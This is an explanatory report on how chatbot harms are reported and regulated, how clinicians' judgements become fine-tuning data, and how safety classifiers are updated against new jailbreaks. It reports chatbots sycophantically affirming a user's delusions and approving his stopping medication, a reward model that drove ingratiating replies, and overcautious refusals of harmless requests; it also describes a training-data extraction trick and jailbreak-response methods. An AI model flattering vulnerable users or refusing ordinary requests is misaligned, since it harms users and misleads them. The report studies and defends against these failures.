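### Journalists, lawsuits and flaw reports

News reports and lawsuits can provide more of the conversation than a database entry, since families often have access to the account. Courts can also require a company to hand over internal documents. Researchers can collect logs directly from users, as Moore and colleagues did with 19 people. All of this takes time, and the people involved have usually already been harmed.

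Security researchers have long reported flaws before anyone gets hurt by telling the company privately, giving it a fixed period to fix them, and then publishing. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities did this after finding that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, could start reproducing its training data, including people's contact details. They informed OpenAI and published about 90 days later. ChatGPT later began to treat such requests as possible violations of its terms. That blocks the trick but leaves the memorised data in the model, so another prompt might still extract it.

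Some companies pay for reports through bounty programmes, but these are mostly designed for attacks. Google's programme for AI products, which opened in October 2025, rewards reports of security flaws and excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Google asks people to report those through the feedback button, because its safety teams need the surrounding context. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past its safeguards on many forbidden questions. Neither programme would pay the man's sister, because nobody attacked the chatbot.

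It is hard to find an outside report that clearly led to a named, retrained model. OpenAI released its October 2025 update 38 days after the Raine family sued. The timing suggests a link, but training on distress may have begun before the lawsuit. Users' complaints about the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a more obvious effect, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. But OpenAI went back to an older version, and the complaints came from a very large number of people at once.

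Government pressure has a clearer record of changing company procedures. After Canadian ministers met OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary wrote a letter promising a direct contact for the Canadian police "per the request of the Ministers". O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return, and local helplines for people in distress. Some changes, including the looser criteria for referring users to the police, came from work that had begun months earlier, according to the letter. The helplines would affect what users see in a conversation, but the letter names no model that OpenAI had retrained or would retrain.

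### Which conversations must a company report by law?

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents or safety data. Their thresholds exclude most harmful conversations.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a company must report | Does the lamp conversation count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, usually within 15 days | No |
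| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | The number of crisis referrals, and the company's procedures for suicidal users | Only if the chatbot referred him to a crisis service |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incidents similar to those in SB 53, within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU's Digital Omnibus moves to December 2027 or later | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Probably not, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
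| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Only if serious harm followed |

One of SB 53's triggers is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Other triggers include injury or death after someone steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of a model. A suicide that followed months of conversation would not qualify, nor would a shooting with as many victims as Tumbler Ridge, even if a chatbot had helped plan it.

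SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. But the figure operators report each year is the number of times their chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. A chatbot that failed to recognise suicidal users would make fewer referrals, so its operator would report a lower number. Without knowing how many users needed help, the public could mistake that lower number for a sign of safety.

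The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring companies to report a fix along with each incident. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The voluntary code of practice for these models gives a company 10 days to report a death after learning of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health. The company must report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still applies to any of its models with systemic risk.

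If the man with the street lamp stopped taking his tablets and went to hospital with psychosis, his case might therefore meet the European threshold. If he lost two weeks of sleep and fell out with his sister, it probably would not. The developer would also have to know what happened to him after he closed the app. The report would go to a regulator, which doesn't have to publish it, so other developers might never learn which change worked.

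### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories sent a letter asking 13 companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The letter cited cases that included the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the recipients, which include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, along with companies known for companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character Technologies. California, where many of the recipients are based, did not sign.

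According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the attorneys general wanted safety tests for sycophantic and delusional replies, recall procedures with a record of success, published timelines for detecting and responding to problems, independent audits and named executives in charge. They also wanted companies to tell users directly if they had been exposed to potentially harmful replies. They argued that laws on defective products, unfair business practices and unlicensed mental health advice might already apply to chatbots.

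A month earlier, Georgetown Law (2025) had published a similar list with more detail about fixes. It proposed a public log of incidents and corrective measures, including the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. This log would supply much of what is missing from the Raine record. Georgetown Law also suggested responding to high-risk outputs within 24 hours. That is enough time to edit a system prompt or pause a feature, but not to retrain and properly test a model.

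The letter did not oblige the companies to answer publicly, and some of its demands raise practical objections. For example, attackers could learn from a detailed log which prompts work. Companies could reduce this risk by waiting to publish until the problem is fixed, as security researchers do, but similar prompts would still work if the fix were too narrow.

Notifying users is harder, because harmful replies are rare and a classifier's false alarms would outnumber them. Even at the 0.1% false positive rate in the earlier example, about 10 in every 11 notices would be mistakes. Human reviewers could remove most of these, but they would have to read more private conversations. The wording would also need care, because a man who believes that a street lamp is sending him messages might take an official notice about his chats as confirmation. A company also can't notify users about conversations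 it no longer has.

The recipients could also argue that such rules should be national. Fox Rothschild noted that the letter coincided with an executive order from President Trump seeking a single US standard for AI regulation. States have acted without waiting for that standard. In 2026 Florida, which had signed the letter, became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in the AI Incident Database.

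## How do bad conversations become training data?

Georgetown Law's proposed public log would record changes to training data, so outsiders could see what a company altered after an incident. Such a change may begin with the conversation about the street lamp, but the developer can't simply add the transcript to the training set. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the replies in its examples, so training on the unedited transcript would teach it to tell other users that families often resist a discovery.

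*Two to Tango* (2026), a paper on choosing data for safe fine-tuning, rules out harmful replies as examples to imitate but finds other uses for them: training a model to recognise unsafe replies, training the main model to avoid them, and testing the main model. For supervised fine-tuning, somebody has to write the reply the man should have received.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described parts of this work, and research on smaller models covers some of the rest. The counts in the lamp example below are hypothetical.

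### From one conversation to a type of failure

Suppose staff search the conversations they are allowed to use and find 49 that resemble the lamp case. It is more useful to search for what the chatbot did, which was to confirm a secret pattern, dismiss a worried relative and approve of stopping medication. The lamp is the least useful detail to search for. Some of the 49 users found messages in radio static or till receipts instead, and ten found them in number plates.

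OpenAI described a similar failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months before it announced its fix. In its example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The chatbot might miss the danger or think he is playing, and could reinforce the idea by asking curious questions. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest. The man with the street lamp also mentioned sleeping four hours a night, so a good description of this type of failure should list lost sleep as a warning sign.

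Counting failures can also show what triggers them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations, removed repeat users and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users argued back in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued back and 9% where they didn't. Training examples in which the user accepts the first answer would therefore miss much of the problem.

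Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, at 38%, and a conversation with a man who believes he receives signals from a lamp might well be classed as spirituality.

Next, staff write the taxonomy. OpenAI's mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as isolated delusions. An entry for the lamp case might look like this.

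| What the user writes | Wanted reply | Unwanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is sending him messages | Take his distress seriously, give the ordinary explanation, ask about sleep | Decode the messages or praise his insight |
| His sister thinks he is ill | Encourage him to talk to her | Suggest that she can't understand the discovery |
| He wants to stop his tablets | Tell him to speak to the prescriber first | Leave it to his own judgement |
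| The lamp flickers, with no other signs | Explain how the light sensor works | Ask about his mental health |

For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted an approach called safe completions, which is based on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the user means harm. This suits the lamp case, where the man's intentions were not the problem.

Writing a taxonomy also requires value judgments. OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that OpenAI has a commercial interest in users becoming attached to ChatGPT. It cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions, but the company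 decides what counts as healthy use.

### Who decides what the reply should have been?

OpenAI draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated replies, analysed them or gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each job.

In the lamp case, a psychiatrist might answer message 140 by asking the man not to stop his tablets before speaking to the doctor who prescribed them. The reply could add that two weeks of short sleep can make ordinary things seem full of meaning, and suggest that he call his sister that evening. Another psychiatrist might leave out the sister, worried that a man who distrusts her would close the app if the reply mentioned her. Both replies are reasonable, and the model will learn whichever one is added to the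 dataset.

The agreement of 71% to 77% among OpenAI's clinicians sounds better than it is, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each rejects half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each rejects only one in five, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but doesn't publish the share of replies they rejected, which this calculation needs. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots in the role of counsellor, a model grader agreed with human experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

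*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of such disagreement. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

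They also differed in consistent ways. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 for being clear about the chatbot's limits. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that this colleague gave a 4. Averaging those scores would give a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

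The low coefficients may exaggerate how much the three psychiatrists disagreed. Reliability falls when the replies being scored are similar in quality, and on suicidal thoughts the scores typically differed from their average by about 0.6 of a point. Three raters are also too few to show how divided psychiatrists are in general, though adding more wouldn't remove a disagreement about what a chatbot should do.

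Raters agree more when they answer narrower questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured guide to score how chatbots handled suicide risk. Their reliability was about 0.77, and counting GPT-4o as an additional rater barely changed it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user (0.80) but much less on whether it endorsed the user's beliefs (0.40). In the lamp conversation, the chatbot's mistake was endorsing what the user believed.

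A developer can drop the examples on which clinicians disagree, but that removes many of the hard cases. Letting one lead clinician decide keeps those cases and gives the model a consistent style, but it applies one school of thought to everyone. OpenAI hasn't explained how it resolved its clinicians' disagreements.

### Variants, harmless look-alikes and test cases

The developer should set some conversations aside for testing before anyone writes more examples. In the lamp case, staff hold back the ten number-plate conversations and keep the other 40 for training. Picking ten at random would be a weaker test, because similar conversations would end up in both the training and test sets, and the model could pass by remembering the wording. *Two to Tango* also advises keeping the data for the final safety test separate.

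The 40 remaining conversations are too few and too alike, so staff create 25 variants of each, or 1,000 examples. They change the lamp to a car horn and the warehouse worker to a retired teacher, and have the delusion develop over 15 messages instead of 140. In a few variants, the relative is wrong and the user is right. Without those, the model might learn to side with relatives whatever they say.

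Anthropic worked in a similar way on relationship advice. It identified how users push back, for instance by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial scenarios around those patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Training on artificial conversations instead of real ones protects privacy, but how realistic the examples are depends on the model that writes them.

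Staff then add 1,000 harmless look-alikes. In one, an engineer asks what three short flashes on a boiler mean, and the flashes are a fault code. In another, a novelist wants a character who receives messages from street lamps. The model should give these requests ordinary, useful answers, and leaving them out would make it more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), an account of training a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes the same precaution. Its safety data combined refusals with harmless requests that the model should help with, and the developers still needed three rounds of training to balance the two.

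### What training does with an example

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) gives the objective for supervised fine-tuning:

L = −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is the input of example i, such as the lamp conversation up to message 140, and yᵢ is the psychiatrist's reply. π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model would produce exactly that reply to that input, and Σ means summing over the examples. L is the loss, a measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights.

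A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss for a reply is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the model gives the psychiatrist's next word a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. When training raises the probability to 0.6, the word adds 0.51.

This method shows the model a good reply but doesn't tell it that the old reply was bad. Preference training uses both. One common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss for a single pair of replies is:

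L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, from the psychiatrist, and y⁻ is the rejected one, which told the man that he knows his own body best. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training began. Each fraction compares how likely a reply is now with how likely it was at the start. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. (*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness* uses a simplified formula that leaves out the frozen copy.)

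At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as the bad reply's probability falls by a larger factor. Developers therefore still have to check what the model writes.

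Training pushes the model toward whichever reply is marked as preferred. If the company had asked the man to choose, he would probably have preferred the flattering one. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that swaps the two replies when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. But someone must first have labelled the flattering reply unsafe, and a grader who looks only for forbidden content might see nothing wrong with it.

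OpenAI and Anthropic describe using reinforcement learning for this stage. The lamp examples would also be a small part of any update. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to its training separately and then combines them into one model, so a fix that worked alone may work differently in the combined model.

### Why older data goes back in

A model that trained only on the 2,000 new examples would see nothing for a while except secret messages and their look-alikes. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) explains the danger. Training on a small set soon leads the model to fit those examples too closely and to drift away from what it learned before. The remedy is to draw the training examples from a mixture:

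mix(p) = (1 − p) · D_new + p · D_old

The developer mixes the new dataset, D_new, with older data, D_old, and p is the older data's share of the mix. If the developer adds 8,000 older examples on cooking, code, fiction and other subjects to the 2,000 new ones, p is 0.8. Whenever the model gets worse at an old ability, the older examples increase the loss, and training corrects the decline.

Too much general data can weaken a safety fix. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data protected the model's other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a similar experiment, in which a small model passed all 16 safety prompts when general data made up 30% or less of the mixture. It passed 15 at 40%, 14 at 50% and 15 at 60%. Sixteen prompts are too few to show where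 safety begins to decline.

Old data sometimes even helps the model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), adding generic text helped as much as having 1.87 times as much instruction-following data. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and only 1.09 for code, which the generic text hardly contained.

If the next update is about spreadsheets, the developer should include some of the lamp examples again, or the update may undo the model's training on how to answer the man. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that safety examples making up about 10% of later fine-tuning were enough to preserve safe behaviour. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, which a random selection would mostly have missed. All these proportions come from research experiments, and the best mixture for a model like ChatGPT may be quite different.

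### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 is the best-documented case of a company retraining a chatbot on this kind of failure. OpenAI followed its five steps for sensitive conversations, from defining the problem to measuring the result. It also revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, to say more explicitly that the models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress.

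Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 model and older ones. OpenAI published results of three kinds.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings: undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 42% fewer (n = 507) |
| Automated test: acceptable replies, August GPT-5 and October GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
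| Production traffic: estimated fall in undesired replies since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The 92% means that an automated grader accepted the new model's behaviour in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests concentrate on cases its existing models handled poorly, so the figures don't mean that 92% of users with psychosis get a good reply, or that 73% got a bad one before.

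Choosing cases this way also makes the new model's improvement look larger than it is. A test made from the old models' weak spots will give those models low scores, and even a new model with just as many weak spots in different places would do better on it. This effect could explain part of the rise from 27% to 92%, though surely not all of it.

OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and it acknowledged in August 2025 that its first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress. The August model therefore started at 77% on self-harm but only 27% on psychosis and mania.

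Failures on the automated mental health test fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, but clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. The test compared the new model with the August GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's own account handled mental health emergencies worse. Other things being equal, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement. The figures don't contradict each other, because the conversations and grading methods may have differed. But OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, used them to teach the model and then graded the model against them, so the model may have learned to satisfy the written guide more fully than it learned to satisfy a psychiatrist.

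Disagreement among the clinicians is unlikely to explain all of a fall of 39% to 52%, particularly as it appeared in all three areas.

The estimates from production traffic come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so a 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For self-harm, the estimate also covers a period in which OpenAI introduced other safeguards, so the reduction can't be attributed to retraining alone.

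Most safety scores in the addendum rose, including some unrelated to distress, such as sexually exploitative content (from 78.5% to 91.0%). The score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which may be chance. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. That rise is small but, with so many questions, probably real. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training on sensitive conversations caused it.

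OpenAI has since extended its training to risks that build up over time, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced tests that simulate long conversations with a distressed user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that in a test of this kind, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the live experiment may have included too few people in danger to reveal the problem.

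### What Anthropic, Google and Meta have published

Anthropic said in December 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude how to answer users who mention suicide or self-harm. The standard for a good answer comes partly from people's recorded preferences and partly from data that Anthropic generates from its idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Anthropic doesn't say how much of each it uses.

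One of Anthropic's tests suits the lamp case well. It takes real conversations that users shared through the feedback button and has a new model continue them from the middle, as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with their own words, which makes changing course harder. In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a broader set of older conversations that might have contained sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive.

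In its 2026 relationship project, Anthropic used the same kind of test on conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models. To find out, it would have to train a second Opus 4.7 without the relationship data, which would be expensive.

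Google has published far less. In *An update on our mental health work*, Bell and Richardson (2026) write that Google trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". They don't describe the training examples or method, and they give no test scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta learned from production traffic, though Meta's aim was to please users. The researchers collected heart reactions to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict which replies would earn one. They then used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety.

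If the man had reacted with a heart to the fortieth message, the flattery would have counted as a success in this dataset. The prediction model receives at most ten earlier turns, too few to show a delusion growing over 140 messages. The safety signal might not have helped either, because its training data focused on prompts and replies with harmful intent.

Han and colleagues observed part of this conflict. Their prediction model penalised justified refusals because users rarely reward them, and filtering out unsafe examples barely helped. When they gave hearts more weight in training, live users left 28% more of them, but the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and it began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

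### What companies don't disclose

In its accounts of the October update, OpenAI doesn't say how many real conversations it used in training, or whether it used them word for word, with names removed, as rewritten scenarios or only as ideas for new examples. It also hasn't published the full taxonomies, the number of replies that clinicians wrote or the share of older data in the mixture.

More information is available about testing than about training. In August 2026, OpenAI described one test made from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. So complaints can become test cases fairly directly, at least for factual errors. OpenAI's description of the training data for the models it tested lists only information that users "provide or generate" and material from trainers, partners and the public internet.

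European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* explains that the official template asks for broad size ranges and for yes or no answers about each kind of source. Even a complete summary wouldn't show how many training examples, if any, came from the lamp conversation.

AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary for that model a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, mainly because it gave general information where the template encourages detail. The lab found no summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the worse self-harm result. Across the industry, AIAL assessed 39 public summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here!*). OpenAI has since published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, which used some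 data collected as late as 6 August 2026.

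## How is a safety classifier updated after a new kind of failure?

Developers can train a safety classifier to recognise a new problem in about a day, whereas OpenAI's retrained GPT-5 of October 2025 came seven weeks after the version it replaced. A developer can therefore update the classifier first and fix the chatbot in a later release. For some failures, including the lamp conversation, updating the classifier is only a stopgap.

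### Why a classifier is quicker to change

Classifiers are much smaller than the chatbots they protect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 1.7 billion weights, which eight graphics processors can retrain in about six hours. Retraining the chatbot itself can change its replies on every subject.

The training examples are also easier to make, because each one needs only a label and a short justification. In the lamp case, someone has to judge whether the chatbot's reply was harmful but doesn't have to write a better one. Two clinicians may agree that the reply was harmful even if they disagree about whether a better one should mention the sister.

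Updating a classifier doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it can't make the chatbot's fiction duller or its facts less reliable. Engineers mainly have to check the classifier's precision and recall. If the new version is worse, they can restore the old one.

But the chatbot's judgement doesn't improve either, because a classifier can only block, flag or reroute messages. Whenever the classifier missed a conversation like the man's, the chatbot would still answer that he knows his own body best. If the classifier blocked message 140, he wouldn't get the answer he badly needs about his tablets. Sending him to another model would help only if that model gave better advice. Blocking is close to a complete fix for a bomb recipe request, though, because a refusal is the right reply.

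### Turning one example into a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for fast updates as an alternative to building a perfect defence. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, asked how much a developer could learn from the first few successful jailbreaks.

Researchers gave a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the approach, then write similar prompts with other harmful aims. The model generated 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak. The researchers then fine-tuned a classifier on the original jailbreak, the synthetic variants and harmless requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The classifier screened prompts before they reached the chatbot.

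The test covered six types of jailbreak and three chatbots, including GPT-4o. With one observed example of each type, new attempts of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The researchers also altered each type, as an attacker might after being blocked, and these versions succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

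Peng and colleagues also tried a cheaper defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to filter out the attacks. It worked well on the original types of attack but lost much more of its effect on altered ones than the fine-tuned classifier did. This suggests that a fine-tuned classifier learns more than the wording of its examples.

The updated classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. The harmless requests used for training and testing also came from the same public collection. The classifier may have learned what that collection looks like, as the researchers acknowledge, and it could make more mistakes on requests from people such as nurses or security engineers.

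The approach works only if somebody notices that an attack has succeeded and the first few successes are tolerable, and no classifier can ensure either by itself. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone where a single reply could cause great harm. It is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to step in.

### How Sangfor's classifier updates itself

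Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a classifier that screens messages to and from its customers' chatbots. Updating it used to take days or weeks for each new threat. Staff found the problem, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new examples by hand and engineers retrained the model. The team could handle three or four new threats a month.

Software has done most of this work since April 2026. Two of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and its lead author worked on the system as an intern there, so the company was partly assessing its own product. The team has published its nine test sets, so outsiders can check some of the results.

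#### Noticing something new

One of the two triggers for an update is a new jailbreak technique, which usually hides a known type of harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's security staff collect these techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, because automatic detection is unreliable.

The other is a harmful subject that the classifier has never learned about, written in ordinary language. Customers report most of these. A bank, for example, noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. To find subjects that nobody has reported, the system also gives each conversation a novelty score:

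s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

φ(x) is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of conversation x. The sum runs over the k training examples closest in meaning to x, each written x′, and Sangfor sets k to 10. The cosine (cos) measures how similar two lists are, up to a maximum of 1. An average similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, while an average of 0.4 gives a score of 0.6, which means the conversation is unlike anything in the training data.

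The system scores each training example the same way, against the rest, and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If traffic looked just like the training data, about 10,000 conversations in every million would count as novel. Staff couldn't read them all, so the system groups similar ones and passes on only groups of at least 30. Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

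Waiting for 30 conversations filters out oddities but delays the response to rare harms. A harm that appears once in 100,000 conversations would take about three million conversations to reach 30, even if the score caught every case. A new harm within a familiar subject may not stand out. For example, a bad answer about stopping tablets could closely resemble thousands of ordinary medical questions. The paper doesn't report how many of the new subjects the score found before a customer did.

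Staff must confirm each update, whatever started it, and supply a written description with at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the system harder to poison. Without it, someone could flood a chatbot with strange messages to try to teach the classifier to block a harmless subject.

#### Writing the examples

Three language models then write about 4,000 examples. Half are harmful and half are harmless, and in most cases they are split evenly between Chinese and English. Using several models adds variety and helps when one refuses to write harmful text.

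When a new jailbreak technique appears, the system rewrites plain requests from a collection of more than 100,000 to use that technique. It rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the technique itself as a sign of danger.

For a new subject, every harmless example closely resembles a harmful one. One harmful example is confident advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. The matching harmless example is equally confident advice, for the same emergency, to open the windows, leave and call for help. If the harmless examples were about cooking or football, the classifier could score well just by flagging every mention of gas.

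Another model checks the labels, using instructions based on the staff's description, and sends faulty examples back for repair. Staff don't read all 4,000 examples, so a mistake in their description could spread to the whole batch.

#### Training on the classifier's own mistakes

The classifier already in service then judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong at least once, or if the classifier's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard examples. It also adds easy examples, up to half as many as there are hard ones for the label that the classifier handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

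The gambling update shows why the two fractions differ. The old classifier mostly erred by letting harmful requests through, and the totals in the paper imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples but only 560 hard harmless ones. Training on those alone would push the classifier towards flagging too much. The system added about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, which made the set slightly less lopsided and helped the classifier retain what it already did well. In total, the system used 2,740 of the 4,000 examples.

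Each update starts from the original base model and trains it on the examples kept from every round so far. This serves the same purpose as mixing older data into a chatbot's fine-tuning. It also prevents a failed round from affecting the next one.

#### Deciding whether to release it

The release rule uses the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Sangfor multiplies it by 100, so a perfect classifier scores 100. The score on the new threat determines what happens next:

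- Below 90, the system writes new examples and tries again. After a second failure, staff take over.
- At 95 or above, the new version is ready for release, provided its score on no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points.
- In all other cases, the classifier gets a round of reinforcement learning, in which a missed harm costs more than a false alarm, and then takes the test again.

### Did the updates work?

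Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to cover 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 of them. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six threats they chose as representative.

| New threat, in order of arrival | F1 before any updates | F1 after its own update | F1 after all six updates |
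|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| A jailbreak technique using role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Another jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including the two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Only the two longer rounds needed reinforcement learning. These times exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat, which could easily be longer than the update for a rare harm.

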